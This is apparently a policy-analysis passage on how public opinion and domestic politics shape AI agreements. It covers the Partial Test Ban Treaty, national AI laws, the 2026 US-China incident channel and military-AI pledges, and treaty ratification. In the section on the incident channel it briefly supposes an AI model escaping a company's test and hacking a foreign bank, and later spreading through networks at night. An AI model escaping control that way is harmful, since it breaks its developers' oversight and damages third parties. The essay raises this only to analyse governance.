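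Researchers can reduce the selection problem by comparing how a state's behaviour changes after it joins a treaty with how behaviour changes in similar states that stayed out. This comparison fails if governments tend to sign just when they were going to change their behaviour anyway. For an AI agreement, it would be more practical to ask what each large developer would have to stop doing on the day the agreement took effect.

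### The Partial Test Ban Treaty

The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 did make the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stop nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. More nuclear tests had taken place in 1962 than in any other year.

Public fear helped put a nuclear test ban on the agenda. In March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific spread fallout over inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the boat's crew died that September. Scientists later found strontium-90, a radioactive substance from the tests, in milk and children's teeth. In November 1961 thousands of women marched in American cities to demand an end to testing.

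But the fear existed for nearly a decade before the treaty. The three governments paused their tests in late 1958, but the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961 and the United States soon followed. The main change between then and 1963 was the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, which brought the two superpowers close to nuclear war and gave both leaders a reason to seek an agreement.

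Negotiators had hoped to ban all nuclear tests, but they could not agree on inspections. Instruments outside a country could detect explosions in the atmosphere, but seismologists could not always tell a small underground test from an earthquake. American negotiators wanted at least seven inspections a year on Soviet territory. The Soviet government feared spying and offered no more than three. The negotiators resolved the dispute by leaving underground tests out of the ban.

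The US Senate approved the Limited Test Ban Treaty in September 1963 by 80 votes to 19, well above the two thirds required. Approval had not looked certain. Early letters to Congress were heavily against the treaty, and President John F. Kennedy encouraged a public campaign for it. Kennedy also needed the support of the military chiefs, who asked for an active programme of underground tests and preparations to resume atmospheric testing if the Soviet Union cheated. He therefore won domestic support partly by promising to continue the arms race in another form.

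Soviet leaders faced no election and allowed no independent protest movement. Nikita Khrushchev wanted to ease relations with Washington and limit the cost of the arms race. A test ban might also make it harder for China, with which Moscow had quarrelled, and for West Germany to acquire nuclear weapons. Concern about fallout reached the Soviet leadership through scientists such as Andrei Sakharov, a designer of the Soviet hydrogen bomb, who privately pressed officials to end atmospheric tests. Concern about frontier AI seems to have reached Chinese leaders in a similar way.

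Underground testing continued because it served both militaries and no longer frightened many people. Each superpower carried out more tests after the treaty than before. China and France refused to sign, and China tested in the atmosphere until 1980. In 1999, when fallout was a distant memory for most Americans, the Senate rejected a treaty banning all nuclear tests by 51 votes to 48. Party politics and doubts about verification also contributed to the defeat.

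The treaty fits the prediction that governments gain more from an agreement when people fear harm from abroad. Fallout crossed borders, so no government could protect its people just by stopping its own tests.

The public also feared a side effect of the weapons more than their continued development. Once the treaty addressed that side effect, pressure for further limits weakened. Something similar could happen if governments responded to public anger about AI by regulating chatbots and data centres but left companies free to build more dangerous models out of public view.

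### AI laws outside the two leading countries

AI laws elsewhere are a rougher but more direct test of whether regime type matters. The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, sorts uses of AI by risk. It bans a few, such as scoring people on their social behaviour, and imposes duties on "high-risk" uses, including hiring, lending and policing. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must assess and reduce severe risks and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that these duties apply to models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

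Europe has since delayed part of the law. The duties for high-risk uses were due to begin in August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission, which proposes EU laws, asked for a delay because the technical standards were not ready and businesses complained about the burden. The new dates are December 2027 for most high-risk uses and August 2028 for AI in products that already have safety rules, such as medical devices.

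The postponement did not cover the duties on powerful models. High-risk rules affect banks, employers and manufacturers in every member state, while the rules on the most powerful models affect a few developers, most of them American. The same difference helped frontier laws pass in American states where broader rules failed. European governments were also less strict when the rules would affect their own companies. In late 2023 France, Germany and Italy, two of which had promising AI companies, argued that developers of such models should follow codes of conduct instead of binding rules.

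South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026. It requires companies to label AI-generated content and manage the risks of "high-impact" systems, and it sets safety requirements for models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. But it also commits the government to supporting the industry. The maximum fine is only 30 million won (about $20,000), and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

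Public alarm probably doesn't explain the Korean law. South Koreans were the least worried about AI in Pew's 25-country survey, while Americans, who were among the most worried, have no comparable federal law. The Korean government wants the country to become one of the world's leading AI powers and seems to think predictable rules will help.

Vietnam is the more useful comparison for China, because a communist party also governs there without competition and relies heavily on growth for support. The government set a growth target of at least 10 percent for 2026. Yet the National Assembly passed a general AI law in December 2025, which took effect in March 2026. The law sorts AI systems into three risk levels and puts the strictest duties on the highest. It also offers companies public funding and regulatory sandboxes.

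The United Arab Emirates has neither competitive elections nor a general AI law. It appointed a minister for AI in 2017, encourages the use of AI throughout government and is building one of the world's largest data centre campuses in Abu Dhabi. Automation threatens its rulers less than it threatens China's. Roughly nine in ten residents are foreigners, whose right to stay usually depends on having a job or a sponsor, so those who lose work to AI are more likely to leave than to protest. Many citizens work for the state, which can protect their jobs.

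| | Competitive elections | Leading AI industry | Income per person | General AI law in force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Yes | No | High | Yes, partly postponed |
| South Korea | Yes | No, but growing | High | Yes |
| United States | Yes | Yes | High | No |
| China | No | Yes | Middle | No |
| Vietnam | No | No | Lower middle | Yes |
| United Arab Emirates | No | No, but growing | High | No |

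Elections explain little of this pattern, since both the democracies and the autocracies include governments with and without a general AI law. Income also explains little, since Vietnam has a law and the much richer Emirates does not. The presence of leading AI developers fits the pattern best. Neither of the two countries that have them has a general law, while three of the other four governments do. A government that regulates mostly foreign companies gives up less growth, and it has no lead in the AI race to protect.

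Six cases are too few to settle the question, especially since they are not independent. South Korea and Vietnam both borrowed the idea of sorting AI by risk, which the EU had made prominent. Having a general AI law is also a crude measure of restraint. China regulates chatbots more strictly than many countries with such a law, and California can impose larger fines on frontier developers than South Korea can.

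Labour markets seem to matter more for limits on disruption than for general laws. China and the Emirates both lack competitive elections and want rapid adoption, but only China has millions of citizens who might lose driving or factory work and would remain in the country to complain. That fits China's caution about robotaxis and labour-intensive industries, and suggests that a government's willingness to slow AI depends partly on who would lose their jobs and whether it has to answer to them, with or without elections.

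## What the United States, China and others have agreed on AI safety

In 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold regular talks on AI, set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and, according to the United States, keep humans involved in military decisions. None of these promises limits what a company may build or how fast a country may deploy AI, so they are a weak test of how much restraint either public would accept.

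### The May and September summits

The two governments had discussed AI before Trump returned to office. Officials met in Geneva in May 2024, and that November President Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Biden considered open lines of communication vital to managing the rivalry, according to the White House's *On the Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024).

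Trump and Xi discussed AI safety in Beijing in May 2026. *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (Lawder, 2026) reported that the delegations planned a protocol of best practices to stop "non-state bad actors" from exploiting the most capable systems. Fudan University (2026), in Shanghai, thought the visit had helped move talks on AI into a more pragmatic framework, while DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* calls the promise of the new channels uncertain.

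The next step came in trade negotiations on September 20, when Vice-Premier He Lifeng discussed AI and economic issues with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Trade Representative Jamieson Greer in New York, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). China's commerce ministry called this the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The American side proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security.

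Xi then paid a state visit to Washington from September 23 to 25, after which each government published its own list of results. The American list is the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), which Stan (2026) quotes in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. The Chinese list appears in Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026).

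| | American version | Chinese version |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology | "Super intelligence" (SI), which the White House says both leaders agreed to use | Artificial intelligence |
| Purpose of the dialogue | "To exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" | To exchange views on AI-related risks and benefits |
| Next meeting | By November | In November |
| Incidents | A bilateral communication channel for SI incidents | A communication channel for AI-related incidents |

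The two versions differ only in the name they use for the technology. Read literally, the American text would cover only systems that may not exist yet. But Trump uses the term for AI in general, and Chinese officials kept their own word for it.

China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, added a promise to jointly prevent "misuse and abuse" of AI, according to The New Indian Express's *Xi-Trump summit advances strategic stability in China-US ties* (2026). That phrase suggests misuse by criminals and terrorists more than AI systems acting against their developers' wishes. But Xi had also spoken in Washington of keeping AI under human control.

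Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026), an Associated Press report, reported no major breakthroughs and said the one-page Chinese statement gave few details. The two countries' militaries agreed to sign a separate memorandum on crisis communication. Wang Zichen, of a Beijing think tank, told the AP that such working-level contacts could make the relationship less dependent on the two leaders.

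### The Shenzhen meeting

Trump and Xi met again on November 19 in Shenzhen, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. Nine days earlier, Bessent had said he expected the two sides to share best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Sharing them would have been the most useful result for frontier safety, because neither country's regulators have much experience with such tests.

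It is unclear whether the November round of the dialogue took place. By December 5 neither government seemed to have announced that it had. The Chinese account of Xi's meeting with Trump, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), does not mention a session. In that account, Xi urged both countries to guard against the security risks of AI and ensure that it "always remains under human control". Trump called for more cooperation on farm products, energy and super intelligence.

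Bessent described a more specific agreement on American television the next day. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes two versions of it. In the first, humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. In the second, no "major military operation" should begin without a human being involved. These would have quite different effects:

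| Situation | "Any military decisions" | "No major military operation" |
|---|---|---|
| An AI system orders a missile strike on a port by itself | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| An officer starts an operation, and drones then choose their own targets | Forbidden | Allowed |
| A ship's defences automatically shoot down an incoming missile | Forbidden | Probably allowed |
| An officer takes ten seconds to approve a list of targets that AI has drawn up | Allowed | Allowed |

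The broad version is hard to believe, since the US Navy has long had defensive guns that can fire automatically when there is no time for a person to react. The narrow version would not restrict most current uses of military AI. Both would allow an officer to approve every machine recommendation, because a human can be "involved" in a decision without really making it.

Xiong's account does not mention military decisions, whereas in 2024 both governments publicly described the promise about nuclear weapons. Beijing may regard Xi's general remark about human control as covering military decisions, or it may not think it has agreed to anything so specific. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that, more than a week after the meeting, neither side had explained how the understanding would work. At a summit in Spain in February 2026, 35 countries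 signed a declaration of shared principles on military AI, but China and the United States did not.

### What the agreements leave out

The published terms do not limit how capable AI systems can be. They contain no threshold like the 10²⁶ operations in American state laws, no list of forbidden abilities and no duty to stop training a model that fails a test. They also give neither side a way to check what the other is doing. Inspectors will not visit data centres, and a government learns of an incident in the other country only if that country chooses to report it.

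Even the reporting duty is vague. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that nobody has explained which incidents are serious enough for the channel or what each side would tell the other. Suppose a model escaped from a test at an American company and broke into a Chinese bank's computers. The company would have to notice and tell the U.S. government. Officials would then have to decide that this counted as an incident and that warning Beijing mattered more than hiding the failure. Someone in Beijing would have to answer, believe the warning and have the authority to act on it.

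The governments have not announced who that person would be. So far economic officials have led the talks. They can offer tariff cuts in return for promises on AI, which might make a deal easier, but they do not test models or command troops. Trump wants to deal with Xi directly, while Xi prefers envoys to settle matters first, according to CSIS's *Don't Blink*. A direct channel between the two leaders would also be slow if a model were spreading through computer networks at night.

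A hotline may go unanswered. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary. Beijing treated contact as something to withhold when relations were bad. An AI incident that looked like an attack would cause the same kind of tension, so regular practice between technical staff might be more useful than a hotline between ministers.

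### Cooperation and tighter chip controls

Bessent has defended cooperating and competing with China as parts of one policy. In May he said it was of "utmost importance" for the United States to keep its lead in AI, and that Beijing wanted to discuss guardrails because of that lead. In November he told an audience in New York that the two countries should "harbor no illusions" about their differences. He also argued that American laboratories' lead was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, which he said were being used in cyberattacks.

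The Commerce Department acted on the competitive part three days before the Shenzhen meeting by further restricting Chinese access to advanced chips, including those in overseas data centres where Chinese customers can rent computing power. The most advanced Nvidia chip that China can buy with a licence is still the H200, which Bessent called second-tier. He also said that Chinese companies had ordered few H200s because they were trying to build their own chips.

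If Bessent is right about Beijing's motives, tighter controls should make China more interested in guardrails. The meeting went ahead after the new restrictions, and Xi still called for cooperation on AI risks, but that call required no concessions from him. China also had its own reasons to talk, since Xi and TC260 had both shown concern about loss of control over AI.

TC260 also counts foreign export controls as a safety risk, so Chinese negotiators may want relief from the controls in return for any serious limit. Washington would find that difficult to give. The United States could present a cap on the training of powerful models as a safety measure, but China might see it as an attempt to make its disadvantage permanent. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that analysts expect the new chip curbs, an unfinished tariff deal and changing politics in Washington to test the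 improvement in relations.

The next opportunity is the G20 summit of large economies in Miami. It takes place on December 14 and 15, according to Global Governance Media's *G20 USA The Miami Summit* (2026), which lists "supporting super intelligence" among the themes. Trump says Xi will attend, according to RIA Novosti's *Трамп анонсировал визит Си Цзиньпина на саммит G20 в Майами* (2026).

New AI limits seem unlikely at the G20 summit in Miami. The United States has asked the G20 not to govern AI, and had cut back the summit's agenda by July. According to sources in *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'* (Patrick, 2026), Washington saw the event largely as a setting for Trump and Xi to meet. The two leaders also have to settle tariff cuts and the future of their trade truce.

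### China's proposals, the Paris Call and the United Nations

China has offered more ambitious plans for global AI governance than the United States has. Xi launched a Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023. It calls for testing systems according to their risk, keeping them under human control, and giving all countries an equal right to develop AI. It also opposes "technological monopolies" and coercive measures that disrupt supply chains, a criticism of American chip controls.

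In July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a Chinese-sponsored resolution on helping poorer countries build and use AI. A year later Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which would probably have its headquarters in Shanghai. The accompanying action plan covers safety, but also infrastructure, data and the spread of AI through industry.

These plans would restrict Chinese companies little, because they contain no cap on capabilities and no inspections. They could bring the government prestige at home and support from developing countries. Public demand does not obviously explain them, since Chinese respondents in Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment slightly preferred national rules to international ones. China does not need American consent to found an organisation, but one without the United States could not restrain one of the two main competitors in AI.

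Smaller coalitions have the same weakness. On November 9, 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web's November report *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft among the companies. The signatories promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but accept no deadlines or common limits on risk. China, the United States, Google and Meta did not sign.

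The Call has one advantage over a treaty, which is that American companies can sign it even when their government will not. It can therefore cover some of the most important developers without going through Congress, but this also makes it easy for them to abandon. An American company that found outside testing too slow could decide that testing was not "appropriate", and no signatory government could force it to continue.

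Two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres went much further, calling for a global framework to manage AI risks, backed by independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's November report *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*. His term ends on December 31, 2026, so his successor will have to do most of the persuading.

The United States is the most likely obstacle. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science and technology adviser, responded to the September agreement with China by warning that "international dialogue cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" and rejecting any "globalist scheme of control". In February 2026 the General Assembly had approved the members of a new scientific panel on AI by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. The Assembly can adopt a framework over American objections, but its resolutions on such matters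 do not bind states.

China has been friendlier to the UN, which gives each country one vote and includes many governments that want Chinese technology. That friendliness might not extend to independent oversight, because inspectors who could examine a frontier laboratory would learn about its chips, data and military customers. Beijing has never proposed giving inspectors that access.

### What the promises cost at home

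Most of these promises are cheap for the governments making them, but some could become expensive if officials took them seriously.

| Promise or proposal | Possible cost at home | Who could stop it from working |
|---|---|---|
| US-China dialogue | Criticism for talking to a rival | Either leader, by sending nobody |
| Incident channel | Admitting a failure by a leading national company | Companies or officials who keep an incident secret |
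| Human involvement in military decisions | Slower weapons, if governments interpret it broadly | Armed forces that interpret it narrowly |
| China's proposed organisation | Money and diplomatic effort | Rival powers that stay out |
| Paris Call | Delays from outside testing | The companies themselves |
| UN framework with oversight | Foreign access to company and military secrets | Any leading AI power that refuses inspectors |

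Legitimacy pressure could do the most damage to the incident channel. China's leadership did not explain the Wuhan robotaxi breakdown to its own public, and it might hesitate to tell the United States about a much worse failure. American officials would worry about leaks to the press and anger in Congress. Confidentiality could make reporting easier for both governments, but neither public could then judge whether its government was using the channel.

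The military promise conflicts less with public opinion, since autonomous systems were the least popular military use of AI in both countries. Trump and Xi each command their country's armed forces and could put a narrow version of the promise into effect by order. Any resistance would probably come from officers who feared that waiting for a human decision would lose a battle.

There is little evidence that public opinion influenced any of the negotiators. The closest is in ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026), which reports that public concern about catastrophe was growing before the Washington summit and that an Anthropic researcher had resigned in protest over safety that month. But the timing alone doesn't show that either affected the negotiators. Trump had recently told reporters that "whoever wins with AI wins", and after the summit he remained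 reluctant to add guardrails that might threaten the American lead.

The influence of AI companies is a little easier to see. Shortly before the summit, OpenAI called for secure channels for governments and critical infrastructure operators to share threats, and its chief executive attended the state dinner with several competitors. ABC News suggested that recent statements by AI executives helped set the stage for the talks. The channel resembles what OpenAI requested, but Bessent's team was already working on an alert system, so the company may have been supporting an idea that officials already had.

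Negotiators explained their aims mainly in terms of security. Bessent spoke of terrorists, criminals, shared risks and misunderstandings between the two systems. Kratsios's attack on "globalist" control probably appealed to Trump's supporters. If so, it is a sign that domestic politics narrowed what the president could accept. Voters' interests are more visible in the trade results. Commersant's *China to buy 17 bil in US farm products per year* reports that China promised in May to buy at least $17 billion of American farm products a year through 2028. Few voters would notice a hotline, but a president facing midterms could point to those purchases when appealing to farmers.

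The midterms had no obvious effect on the AI talks. Washington and Beijing had agreed on the dialogue and channel more than five weeks before the vote. The military understanding came 16 days after the vote, but that same day Trump told foreign leaders that the United States opposed robust regulation.

Chinese leaders' motives are even harder to judge, because they do not publish their debates. Xi said in Washington that AI should serve "the well-being of the people", which fits a government that depends on performance legitimacy, but Chinese leaders say this about most policies. China's public statements contain no sign that fear of unemployment or unrest led Beijing to seek the agreement, though domestic pressure may have mattered in private. On the available evidence, public opinion left both leaders free to make promises that required little sacrifice, and did not push them to make more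 demanding ones.

Sarah Kreps, director of Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, is quoted by ABC News as saying that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe, but that aggressive joint action is very difficult because both have told the world how valuable AI is for competition. In Fearon's terms, slowing down would now carry audience costs.

### Treaties in Washington and Beijing

The 2026 agreements between Trump and Xi needed no vote because they are political promises, not treaties. A binding limit on advanced AI would probably need the two-thirds Senate vote that treaties require. The Senate can also attach conditions to a treaty, and the president can decline to ratify it even after the Senate approves it. Each party will have enough seats in the new Senate to block a treaty by itself.

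Presidents often avoid this vote by choosing another form of agreement:

| Form | Approval in the United States | How a later president could leave |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty | Two thirds of senators present | Usually by giving the notice that the treaty requires |
| Agreement that Congress approves by law | A majority in each chamber, and usually 60 senators to end debate | By giving notice, though the domestic law stays until Congress repeals it |
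| Executive agreement | The president, within existing legal powers | By giving notice |
| Political promise | The president | By deciding to |

The easier forms of agreement may not be enough for a serious limit. The president can order the armed forces to keep a human involved, but would probably need a law from Congress to stop a private company from training a powerful model. Congress could then block the agreement by not passing that law, even if it never voted on the agreement itself.

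China's constitution gives the decision on important treaties to the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, the national legislature. The State Council can approve many lesser agreements itself. The Standing Committee follows the Party's leadership, so it has no independent veto like the Senate's. Opposition would come earlier, from ministries or generals who tried to persuade Xi not to sign. Once Xi had decided, regulators could order companies to comply within days.

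China does not always ratify the treaties it signs. In 1996 the United States and China both signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which the Senate later rejected. China has not ratified it either, although no opposition party stood in the way. Chinese leaders face no domestic veto, so they can approve an agreement quickly when they want to, but they can also leave one unratified for decades without having to explain why.

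A difficult vote can make a promise more believable. A president would almost certainly need support from both parties to win the votes of 67 senators, so a successor from either party would have some reason to keep the agreement. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran had no such support. That year 47 Republican senators warned Iran's leaders that the next president could revoke it, and Trump withdrew in 2018. China's leaders could reasonably expect a successor to treat Trump's promises on AI the same way after January 2029.

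Even Senate approval does not guarantee that the United States will stay in a treaty. In 1972 the Senate voted 88 to 2 to approve a treaty with the Soviet Union limiting missile defences, and President George W. Bush withdrew from it 30 years later without asking the Senate.

Chinese promises are harder for foreigners to assess than American ones. Xi faces no term limit and may have to live with an agreement for longer than any American president. But foreigners can learn almost nothing from the Standing Committee's approval about whether ministries, generals and companies support the agreement, since the Committee would have approved it anyway. Violations would also be harder to discover. Journalists, whistleblowers and members of Congress might expose a secret training run in the United States, but their Chinese counterparts would risk prison for doing so. Without inspections, Beijing would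 therefore know more about American conduct than Washington would about China's.

Ease of signing matters more than credibility for a dialogue or a hotline, because neither side gives up much if the other loses interest, and an unanswered call would soon make that clear. But a country that kept to a cap on training while its rival cheated could fall behind before it found out. For a cap, the slower American process would be worth the trouble if it came with inspections in both countries.

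Congress could pass a licensing law, such as the proposed MONITOR Act, to give the federal government legal power over American developers before any treaty existed. The law would also show the Chinese government that American legislators were prepared to accept a limit at home, which a president's signature alone cannot show.
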